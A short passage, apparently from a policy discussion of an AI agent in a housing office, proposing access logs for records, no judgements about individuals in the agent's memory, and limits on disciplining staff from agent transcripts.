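- The system logs everyone who opens the records, and a union or staff representative can inspect that list.
- The agent's memory files contain no judgements about individual clerks or tenants.

The limit on discipline should apply to managers and not to the tenant, who would still be entitled to the records about her. It also shouldn't cover only junior staff. The people who wrote the agent's rules and designed the approval screen leave few traces in a transcript, so an employer that disciplined people based on transcripts alone would mostly discipline clerks.
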